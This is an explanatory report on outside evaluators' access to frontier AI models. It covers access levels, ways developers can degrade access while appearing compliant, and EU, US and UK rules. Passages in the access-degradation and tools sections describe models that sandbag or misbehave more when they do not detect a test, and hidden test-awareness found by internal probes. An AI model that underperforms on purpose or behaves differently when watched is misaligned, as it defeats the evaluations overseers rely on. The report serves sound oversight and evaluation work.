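# Third-party access to AI models for evaluation: how it can be degraded while appearing compliant, and how this is detected and prevented

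## What does it mean to give outsiders access to an AI model?

In a third-party evaluation, someone outside the company that built an AI model (the developer) tests the model or reviews its safety. The evaluator may be a government institute, a nonprofit, an academic team or a hired firm. The leading American AI companies keep their most capable models on their own servers, so outside evaluators can learn about these models only through the access the developer provides.

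Outsiders can have access to a model and still get little use from it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes testers who often share a single connection to an unreleased model with other testers and work under a usage cap. They hit the cap quickly and cannot run large or thorough tests before release.

### Outputs, internals and background

The connection is usually an API (application programming interface), a channel through which the evaluator's software sends text to the developer's servers and gets the model's answer back. An evaluator who has only this has black-box access, meaning they can see the model's inputs and outputs but nothing in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes the term from software testing and distinguishes it from white-box and outside-the-box access. White-box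 access lets the evaluator inspect or modify the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). It also covers fine-tuning, which is further training on data the evaluator chooses. Outside-the-box access covers information about the model, such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the internals, and how much the evaluator can see varies widely.

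Each kind of access shows something the others don't. Sending requests shows how the whole product behaves, including its filters, which weights or documents alone can't show. To illustrate what access to the internals adds, Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user. A black-box tester can try many conversations in which the user sounds conservative or liberal and see whether the answers shift. A white-box tester can check whether the model's internal state records which kind of user it is talking to. If it doesn't, that is much stronger evidence than the black-box test can provide that the model won't pander on that basis. Background documents can show that an unrepresentative group of people produced the training data, so the evaluator knows which social biases to look for.

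Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a serious audit, mainly because a query can reveal a failure, but no finite number of queries can prove that none exists unless the evaluator adds further assumptions. The space of possible inputs is far too large to cover. They also point out that a developer who knows the test questions can game the evaluation by changing the model's answers to them while leaving the underlying flaw in place.

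Casper and colleagues concede, however, that some black-box attacks on language models compete with white-box ones, and that nobody yet knows how to scale up a thorough analysis of a model's internals. Much of the evidence for white-box access also comes from openly available models. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues noted that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models.

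Developers, however, have looked inside their own models. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview. The possibility of being in a test came up in the model's written reasoning 0.8% of the time. Probes of its internal activations found signs of unwritten suspicion 6.5% of the time. A tester with only the text would have missed most of what the probes picked up. Apollo Research is an outside evaluator and would benefit from deeper access, but the figures are Anthropic's.

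### The practical terms

Two evaluators can both have "black-box access" and be in very different positions, because so much depends on the settings.

The version of a model that outsiders test may differ from the one that is released. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, and outsiders may be given a checkpoint, which is a copy saved at some point in training. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had several checkpoints of the OpenAI model. It reported on the one described to it as the representative launch candidate, and had to take that description on trust. A model's answers can also change through quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model costs less to run, even though the model's name stays the same.

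Access also depends on which safeguards are active. OpenAI switched off the API filters that block hazardous biology questions and also supplied a "railfree" variant without the model's learned refusals. One of SecureBio's tasks asked the model to design genetic sequences that evade the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. The safeguarded launch candidate refused, while the railfree variant set a new high score, reliably finding a known (if impractical) way past a commercial screening algorithm. With only the safeguarded version, SecureBio would not have learned whether the model could do the task.

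Evaluators need many requests to detect rare behaviour reliably, so a rate limit can weaken their tests. A rate limit caps how many requests, or how many tokens (pieces of text), a user may send or receive in a given time. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every thousand attempts. An evaluator whose quota allows 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of never seeing it, since 0.999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.37. Bringing that chance below 5% takes roughly 3,000 attempts, for one behaviour under one set of conditions. Charnock and colleagues warn that the rate limits on ordinary commercial access may prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. As a partial workaround, they note that evaluators can estimate how often a behaviour occurs from fewer samples if the developer reveals log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each token.

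Evaluators also have little time, and they spend much of it on elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance out of it with better prompts, tools and supporting software. SecureBio (2026) had access to its two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, from 2 to 9 April 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators given three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or re-run those that failed. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

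Documents and staff can make up for some of this. An evaluator who can read the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may be able to tell whether the model failed to answer a question because it couldn't or because its instructions forbade it. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer can take weeks or months to find good settings for fine-tuning. An evaluator who has those settings doesn't need to repeat the search.

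The last part of access is the right to publish. SecureBio lets a developer read its report before publication and identify confidential business information for removal, but the developer cannot cut unfavourable findings. If SecureBio thinks its access was insufficient, it says so in the public version.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues tried to put outsiders' access on a scale. They separate access to the model, information about it, and time, then combine the three into levels, each of which includes the one below it.

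| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box API; checkpoints; variants without refusals; the model's written reasoning; safety filters on or off | Adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds activations and other internals, finetuning toward a custom objective, and full access to the filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data; system prompt; summary statements about internal tests; details of safeguards | Adds internal test methods and the settings used when the model runs | Adds full internal test reports, the contents of datasets and filter thresholds |
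| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step-changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues argue that wider access reduces both false negatives, where the evaluator misses dangerous abilities, and false positives, where the evaluator overestimates the danger. It reduces false negatives because fine-tuning and internal probes bring out behaviour that ordinary prompts don't. It reduces false positives because an evaluator with more time and context can repeat a surprising test and find out what caused the result. The claim about false negatives is better supported, since experiments on open models back it and SecureBio's railfree result is consistent with it. For false positives, Charnock and colleagues offer plausible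 reasoning but no experiment. Fewer false positives would also give developers a self-interested reason to grant wider access.

They consider AL2 within reach of the leading companies today, but the access given in practice has fallen well short of it. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is too little time to meet even AL1.

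The definitions of these levels aren't settled yet either. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report that the think tank RUSI produced with Google's support, uses the same three levels but defines them differently. In its table, evaluators get the model's raw written reasoning and its system prompt only at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1. A developer and an evaluator could therefore agree on "AL1" access in good faith but mean different things by it.

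### Promised access and actual access

Nominal access is the access granted to an evaluator by an agreement or law. Effective access is what the evaluator can find out with the access provided. Access is degraded when effective access falls materially below nominal access, whatever the cause.

SecureBio's work on OpenAI's Astra model shows the difference between access that falls short of what was promised and a promise that was inadequate to begin with. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to five business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and in the end received four. The missing day was a shortfall, but the larger problem was that even five days was too few. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. The shared connection in the Axios report is harder to classify. If the agreement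 specified a volume of requests, the cap degraded the access. If it specified only "API access", the developer delivered what it promised, and the problem was the terms.

Another way to judge outsiders' access is to compare it with what insiders get. Apollo Research proposes that external evaluators receive access functionally equivalent to that of the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. A 2026 forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, calls the difference between the two groups' access the "model access gap". This comparison works even when the written promise of access is vague.

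### Why the cause is hard to see

Access degrades for at least four reasons. The developer may degrade access on purpose while appearing to comply, which is gaming. It may neglect the evaluator, for example by not assigning an engineer or by giving the computing capacity to paying customers. Something may break. Or the developer may have a good reason to hold something back, such as protecting security or trade secrets.

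Developers have a motive to game outside access because a thorough audit can expose weak performance, vulnerabilities or careless risk management. Casper and colleagues list reputational harm and legal liability among the reasons developers have to limit access. But developers also have legitimate reasons to restrict it. An outsider who sees log-probabilities can work out details of a model's architecture, and a leaked account on an unfiltered model would be very useful to a criminal. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, described a sustained attack on its systems in May 2026 by hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models. A developer that tightened METR's permissions after reading that account would not be acting in bad faith.

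Technical faults are so common that they hide other problems. In March 2026 a thief stole one of METR's API keys and used up about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR said nobody noticed the theft partly because large tests on pre-release models had accustomed its staff to "weird rate limit and API errors", many of them spurious. Evaluators could probably mistake a quietly lowered quota for an ordinary fault too.

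All four causes look alike to an evaluator, who sees an error message, a slow response or a document that doesn't arrive. The developer holds most of the evidence that would distinguish them, including server logs, staffing decisions, internal messages and records of the service other users received at the same hour. An evaluator with black-box access has none of this evidence. NPR's account of the lost day with Astra gives no cause. Asking the developer is also risky, because evaluators mostly depend on voluntary invitations. "You have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. The causes can also overlap, as when a developer uses a genuine security concern as cover for a broader restriction than it justifies.

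A model that underperforms on its own is a separate problem. Some models behave differently when they detect signs of a test, and some can deliberately score below their ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, tested the effect of such awareness on the model o3 by editing its written reasoning. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when passages about being in a test were removed, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when such passages were inserted. Models can behave in these ways even when the developer provides all the hours and requests it promised, so better service would not fix the problem. However, the experiment required rewriting the model's reasoning midway, which standard black-box access does not allow.

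## What access do current laws and agreements require?

An evaluator can't show that a developer gave less access than required unless the requirement is written down. Among the main European, American and British laws and agreements, only the EU's AI Act lets a public authority demand access to a model and fine the developer for not giving it. The others either rely on voluntary cooperation or require developers to publish safety documents, but not to give outsiders access to their models.

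### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and adds duties for those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces both through its AI Office.

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, plus any other information it needs to check compliance. Under *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office can also test the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It may do this if the documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can appoint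 independent experts to do the testing, but the article gives other evaluators no right of access.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer that fails to make a model available for evaluation, even if the model turns out to be safe. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Negligence should be easier to prove than deliberate gaming, and a careless developer could be liable even if nobody meant to spoil the test. The developer probably wouldn't be liable for a fault it took reasonable care to avoid.

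Article 101 is less clear about access that is granted but works badly. It also allows fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", but only in response to requests for documents and information under Article 91. If a developer connected the AI Office to a weaker version of its model, the Commission would probably have to argue that it never received access to the model it asked for.

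The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) closes much of this gap with more detailed rules. It has applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Each decision requesting access must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. It may also set minimum standards for latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how much it can process in a given time). The access can cover the weights, the source code and the servers that host the model, and can include every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must keep the access free of constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation".

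That clause comes closer to banning degraded access than anything else in these instruments. It can cover shortfalls that the Commission didn't foresee when it wrote its decision, whatever their cause. However, the regulation doesn't define "materially impede", and the Commission doesn't have to set minimums for latency and throughput. If it sets none, it will have to argue afterwards about how slow is too slow. A developer can also ask for a later deadline if it gives reasons in time. The Commission has not yet publicly applied this wording to an AI developer, though it has experience with a comparable duty on social media companies to share data with researchers.

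The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's tests, which makes the tests harder to game. But the developer would then have no server logs to explain a failure, so the Commission would need to keep its own record of every request, error and response time.

The Commission must consider any contracts that experts have had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months when it appoints them. The regulation doesn't exclude such experts outright, but a strict reading would rule out many of the people who know most about testing unreleased models, because they learned it by working with the developers.

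Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers have a reason to degrade access, because an evaluation that finds nothing can't support a request to reduce a risk. The Commission has five years after a deception ends to discover it and impose a fine. Each new request for access restarts that period, up to an overall limit of ten years in most cases.

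### How far EU enforcement has gone

Until August 2026, the European Commission depended on companies to offer access to their models voluntarily. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access. A Commission spokesperson avoided saying whether the Commission had formally asked for access to Mythos.

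The Commission's powers to investigate and fine these developers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some of the questions concerned independent external evaluations, so the AI Office has at least begun asking what access outsiders get.

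By late November, the Commission had moved on to asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged the EU to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The public record does not yet show the Commission going beyond questions and using its power to demand access to a model.

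Staffing may be one constraint, since the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit that small would struggle to evaluate every major release in depth, although it can bring in experts.

### The EU Code of Practice

Independent evaluators have more to gain from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which independent experts wrote to help developers meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, that xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and that Meta has not signed.

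Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, and to give them "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, but it doesn't define "adequate". An appendix gives examples instead:

- **Model:** activations, gradients (which show how changes inside the model would affect its output), logits (the raw scores behind each choice of token), written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safety measures.
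- **Information:** the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results.
- **Time:** at least 20 business days, for most risks and methods.
- **Resources:** enough computing capacity for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, plus engineering help to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores.

It's unclear how binding these examples are. Under the glossary, a list introduced by "including" is a minimum, which would make access to activations and logits compulsory. But the list of internals begins "including, as appropriate", so a developer can argue that a particular test doesn't need that access. The Code explicitly gives the 20 days as an example. OpenAI signed the Code and agreed to five business days for SecureBio's work on Astra. This doesn't prove a breach, because OpenAI could argue that the method needed less time or that other evaluators had longer.

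The Code lists adjusting rate limits among the ways to bring out a model's full abilities in a test, but its security appendix also recommends limiting output rates to make the model's weights harder to steal. A developer that imposed a tight cap could therefore cite the Code as its reason, and the evaluator would have to show that the cap was tighter than security required.

A developer can skip external evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that meets the Code's conditions. It can also go ahead without external evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, though the Code doesn't specify how much.

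After release, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, including its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safety measures. The exemption for similarly safe models applies here too. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions. Signatories can delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing would materially increase the risk.

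One reporting duty could help the AI Office detect degraded access. In its safety report to the office, a developer must describe the access and resources it gave to its own testers and to outside evaluators, or arrange for the outside evaluators to describe theirs directly. The AI Office can then compare what the two groups received. If only the developer writes the account, the comparison depends on the developer accurately describing the access it provided.

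Breaking the Code carries no penalty of its own, but it weakens a developer's claim to comply with the Act. Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider commitments made in codes of practice when it sets a fine.

### The United States: agreements and pledges

The federal government's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The parties didn't publish the full text, so outsiders can't tell how much access CAISI was due, and neither they nor Congress can easily tell whether it received less. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no general legal power to make a developer hand over a model.

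President Trump added a second voluntary route on 2 June 2026 with an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order gave agencies until 1 August to design a framework under which developers could show the government their models before release (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The National Security Agency administers classified tests under the order, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The tests measure how good a model is at hacking, which determines whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". A model that was weak at hacking but dangerous in biology might therefore fall outside the scheme.

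Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says that under the order, developers can give the government access to covered models "for up to 30 days" before releasing them to selected partners. This sets no minimum, so one day of access would satisfy it. Even the full 30 days contain about 21 business days, just over the Code's example of what most evaluations need. The order also states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advised developers considering the review to assess the scope of the access and the safeguards for it, which suggests that the order left much of this open. Access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure conditions, according to NTD's *Trump Signs AI 'Cyber Defense' Executive Order* (2026).

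Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (since listed by the White House as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to put in place internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

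Under the Accord, the external auditor assesses whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An auditor could do much of this from documents and interviews without running the model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method. Each company's contract with its auditor will therefore determine how much access the auditor gets, as private contracts already do for evaluators who work inside a developer.

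The companies added deadlines in early December. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the January date. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, even if the auditor had not yet examined anything.

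The auditor's task has also become less clear. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that the team and the auditor will "monitor model safety". That sounds broader than checking controls and could require continuing access to the models. A company and its auditor can now each cite a White House text in a disagreement about what access the work requires.

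### State laws and bills

California and New York require more disclosure than the federal government does, but neither gives outside evaluators a right to test a model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a safety framework, which must include their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A company could comply by truthfully reporting that it used none. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law would not help an evaluator get better access, but a company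 that described a hurried test as thorough would take a legal risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Congress could override parts of such laws. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan discussion draft that would temporarily pre-empt certain state AI laws.

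Lawmakers have proposed stronger duties. California's SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make developers submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code and weights on request. Developers that did not comply would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. The bill would give government testers extensive access, but it would not by itself give independent evaluators any.

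### The United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release but has no legal right to do so. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* describes its testing as voluntary. Under this arrangement, the institute had early access to Mythos Preview when the EU, despite having a relevant law, had none. The arrangement was easily interrupted in September 2026.

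Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had access, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. But the institute had been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

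In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again be able to test models before release. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Bloomberg, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, carried by NDTV Profit).

An evaluator may also lose access because a developer is following its own government's wishes, as may have happened in this episode. The institute could not hold either company to a legal duty, and a contract might not have helped much if it let the companies defer to American security requests.

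### How the instruments compare

"Open" in the table means that the instrument leaves the matter to the developer or to a later decision or contract.

| Instrument | Model version | Quantity of access | Time | Information | Publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and implementing regulation | Commission specifies; can include weights | Commission may set minimum latency and throughput | Deadline for providing access; length of testing open | Documents on request | Open | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
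| EU Code of Practice | Includes the version with fewest safety measures, "as appropriate" | "Adequate" computing budget | 20 business days, as an example | System prompt, training data and past results, as appropriate | After release, delay of up to 30 business days, with exceptions | None of its own |
| CAISI agreements (2024) | Major new models, before and after release | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | No general power to compel access |
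| June 2026 executive order | "Covered frontier models" | Open | Up to 30 days | Open | Nondisclosure conditions | None for declining |
| White House Accord | None named | Open | Hire auditor by 31 December 2026; no date to finish | Open | Auditor reports to board committee | None |
| California SB 53 | No access duty | No access duty | No access duty | Safety framework and release reports | Developer describes evaluators' role | Up to $1 million per violation |
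| New York RAISE Act | No access duty | No access duty | No access duty | Safety framework and incident reports | Developer publishes its framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| UK institute's arrangements | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | None |

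## How can access terms be met on paper while the access is worth little?

An access agreement has to settle which model the evaluator gets and with which safeguards, how fast and for how long they can use it, which tools and documents come with it, what they may investigate, and what they may publish. On every one of these points, a developer can keep to the wording while the evaluator learns little. Outsiders seldom get to see the wording, because AI evaluations almost always run under confidential contracts that the two sides negotiate case by case, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their paper proposes a system of outside audits for AI companies, and its several dozen contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research. An appendix on current practice lists the practical obstacles that evaluators meet:

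- "crushingly low" rate limits;
- providers that switch to a weaker or quantized model when their servers are overloaded, without telling anyone;
- model updates during the test, which invalidate the earlier results;
- API faults that appear only after hours of running;
- faults peculiar to very large, slow models, such as servers that time out;
- unannounced changes, such as new reasoning settings, that break assumptions built into the evaluator's software;
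- too little time for a thorough assessment;
- few ways to check whether the model has changed.

The appendix draws partly on the contributors' own experience. It doesn't name companies or give frequencies, so it is good evidence that these problems occur but doesn't show how often. These problems could all occur without breaking a promise of "API access to the model".

### Model version

If an agreement identifies the model only by name, the developer can change the model without changing the name. For this reason *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores companies on how they disclose changes to released models, gives credit only for an identifier that belongs to a single version, not for a family name or a label such as "latest". Even such an identifier may not fully specify what evaluators are given, since the same version can run at a lower numerical precision.

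Evaluators who can't be sure which version of a model they are testing can't say which version their results describe. If the model changes halfway through a test, the combined score describes neither version. If it changes between the test and the release, the score describes a version that the public never gets.

The evaluator may notice that scores on the same questions shift from one day to the next. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) shows how little an evaluator can learn from such a shift. The auditors kept their own code and settings fixed, so they could rule out a change on their side. But their 2025 responses did not record which model had answered, and they had no billing record. They could show that the model behind a name had changed, but not why. They had run each test once per date, so they couldn't tell whether a shift in Anthropic's Claude over five weeks was real or noise.

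Some noise is unavoidable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, notes in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that answers vary even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of how the provider groups requests on its servers. The guidance recommends a small trial run to check that scores roughly match those published by the developer or others. That would expose a badly degraded model, but for an unreleased model the only published scores may be the developer's own, and often there are none.

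The model that evaluators test may differ from the final product for an innocent reason, such as last-minute repairs. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change significantly during a test of 20 business days. Letting evaluators start early, as they usually ask, therefore makes such a difference more likely.

### Safeguards and configuration

An agreement to provide "the model" may cover none of the surrounding software that chatbot users also interact with. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on the obstacles to testing health chatbots, lists system prompts, safety filters, memory features and routing (the rules that decide which model handles a request) among the parts that may change without notice.

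The right configuration depends on what the evaluator wants to know. SecureBio needed the safeguards off to measure a dangerous ability, but a test of whether the public product is safe needs the same safeguards that customers have. A developer that supplies only one configuration can still meet a requirement to supply the model, even if the evaluator needed the other one.

Unusually generous access can also undermine a test. Brundage and colleagues observe that some tests examine the developer's defences across its whole platform, such as its ability to catch a user who splits a harmful project among several accounts. These tests lose their value if the developer gives the tester special treatment.

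Refusals are the most visible sign of a wrong configuration, but some refusals are subtle. The International Network advises evaluators to read transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs, because the average score can hide them. It also lists innocent technical causes of poor answers, including bugs in the software that runs the model and errors in the chat template, the format that marks where each speaker's turn begins. An ambiguous instruction from the evaluator can also produce a refusal. Developers have an obvious safety reason to hesitate before handing out an unfiltered model.

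### Quantity and speed of service

Agreements often don't specify the volume of requests, so a slow service can ruin a test without refusing any of them. If a harmful behaviour occurs once in every 1,000 runs, as in the earlier example, an evaluator with 3,000 runs has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the slow service limits the evaluator to 300 runs, the chance falls to about 26% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). Both figures assume that the runs are independent and the evaluator recognises the behaviour whenever it occurs.

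If each run uses 200,000 tokens, as it might when the model works through a long task with tools, the full test needs 600 million tokens. The speed of service then determines how much of the test fits into a fixed 100-hour window.

| Tokens per minute | Time needed for 3,000 runs | Runs completed in 100 hours | Chance of seeing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 hours | 3,000 | about 95% |
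| 10,000 | about 42 days | 300 | about 26% |

A tenfold cut in speed makes a test much weaker, even though the evaluator might still truthfully report that the behaviour never appeared. After 3,000 clean runs, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the behaviour occurs less than about once in 1,000 runs. If the slower access allows only 300 runs, they can say only that it occurs less than about once in 100.

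An unannounced model swap can have a similar effect. If half of the 3,000 runs went to a compressed model that never showed the behaviour, only 1,500 could reveal it, and the chance of seeing it at least once would fall to about 78%.

Slow service also limits how long each attempt can be. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models as agents, which work through tasks in many steps and use more tokens the longer they work. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved around 8% of the narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. At 10,000 tokens a minute, a 30-million-token attempt takes 50 hours.

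A small token budget can make a model look much weaker than it is. AISI estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to still succeed 80% of the time. For the most capable models it tested, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. An evaluator with a tight quota has to choose between many short attempts, which can reveal rare behaviour, and a few long ones, which can reveal the limits of the model's ability.

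The effect of a token cap varies by subject. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A tight cap might therefore make a hacking test nearly useless but have little effect on a test of medical advice.

Unlike a swapped model, slow service is easy to see. The evaluator can record every error, delay and completed run, and compare the totals with what the test required. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, steps, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from a constrained test. But the records don't explain why the service is slow. The developer may have too few servers for a new model, or the evaluator's own software may be sending requests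 badly.

### Time window

A promise of two weeks' access can mean two calendar weeks or two weeks of usable service. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists published testing periods that range from three working days to several weeks. An AI model compiled the list, and miclchen spot-checked it. The list includes a warning that access granted seven days before launch doesn't imply seven days of testing.

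Faults can quickly use up a short access window. Suppose the window is five business days. If a fault appears after eight hours of running and the developer takes another day to fix it, the evaluator has lost two of the five days and must start the run again. If the developer releases a new version of the model partway through, the evaluator must either repeat the earlier tests or report on a model that the developer has already replaced.

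Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators given one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. A clean result then means just that the evaluator found nothing obvious, not that the model is safe. A short window also makes whatever else the developer provides less useful, because evaluators don't have time to study a large set of documents or learn to use a new tool.

The warning signs are an account that started working late, promised items that arrived late, and many hours of downtime. The innocent explanation is usually the release schedule, since a developer may not have a near-final model until shortly before launch. A longer evaluation also ties up staff to supervise it.

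### Tools and settings

"Access to the model's reasoning" could mean the full written reasoning behind every answer, or a handful of examples. Brundage and colleagues found that in pilots which reveal the reasoning, developers tend to share fixed examples rather than the reasoning for each query. From examples the developer picks, an evaluator can learn what the reasoning looks like, but not why the model gave a suspicious answer in the evaluator's own test.

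Apollo Research treats a model's raw reasoning as one indicator of whether a deceptive answer was deliberate or accidental. But even complete reasoning may not show that a model suspects it is being tested, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this suspicion in two of its models, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Outside evaluators who can't suppress these patterns can't repeat that experiment, so they can't rule out that good behaviour in their tests depends on the model recognising them as tests.

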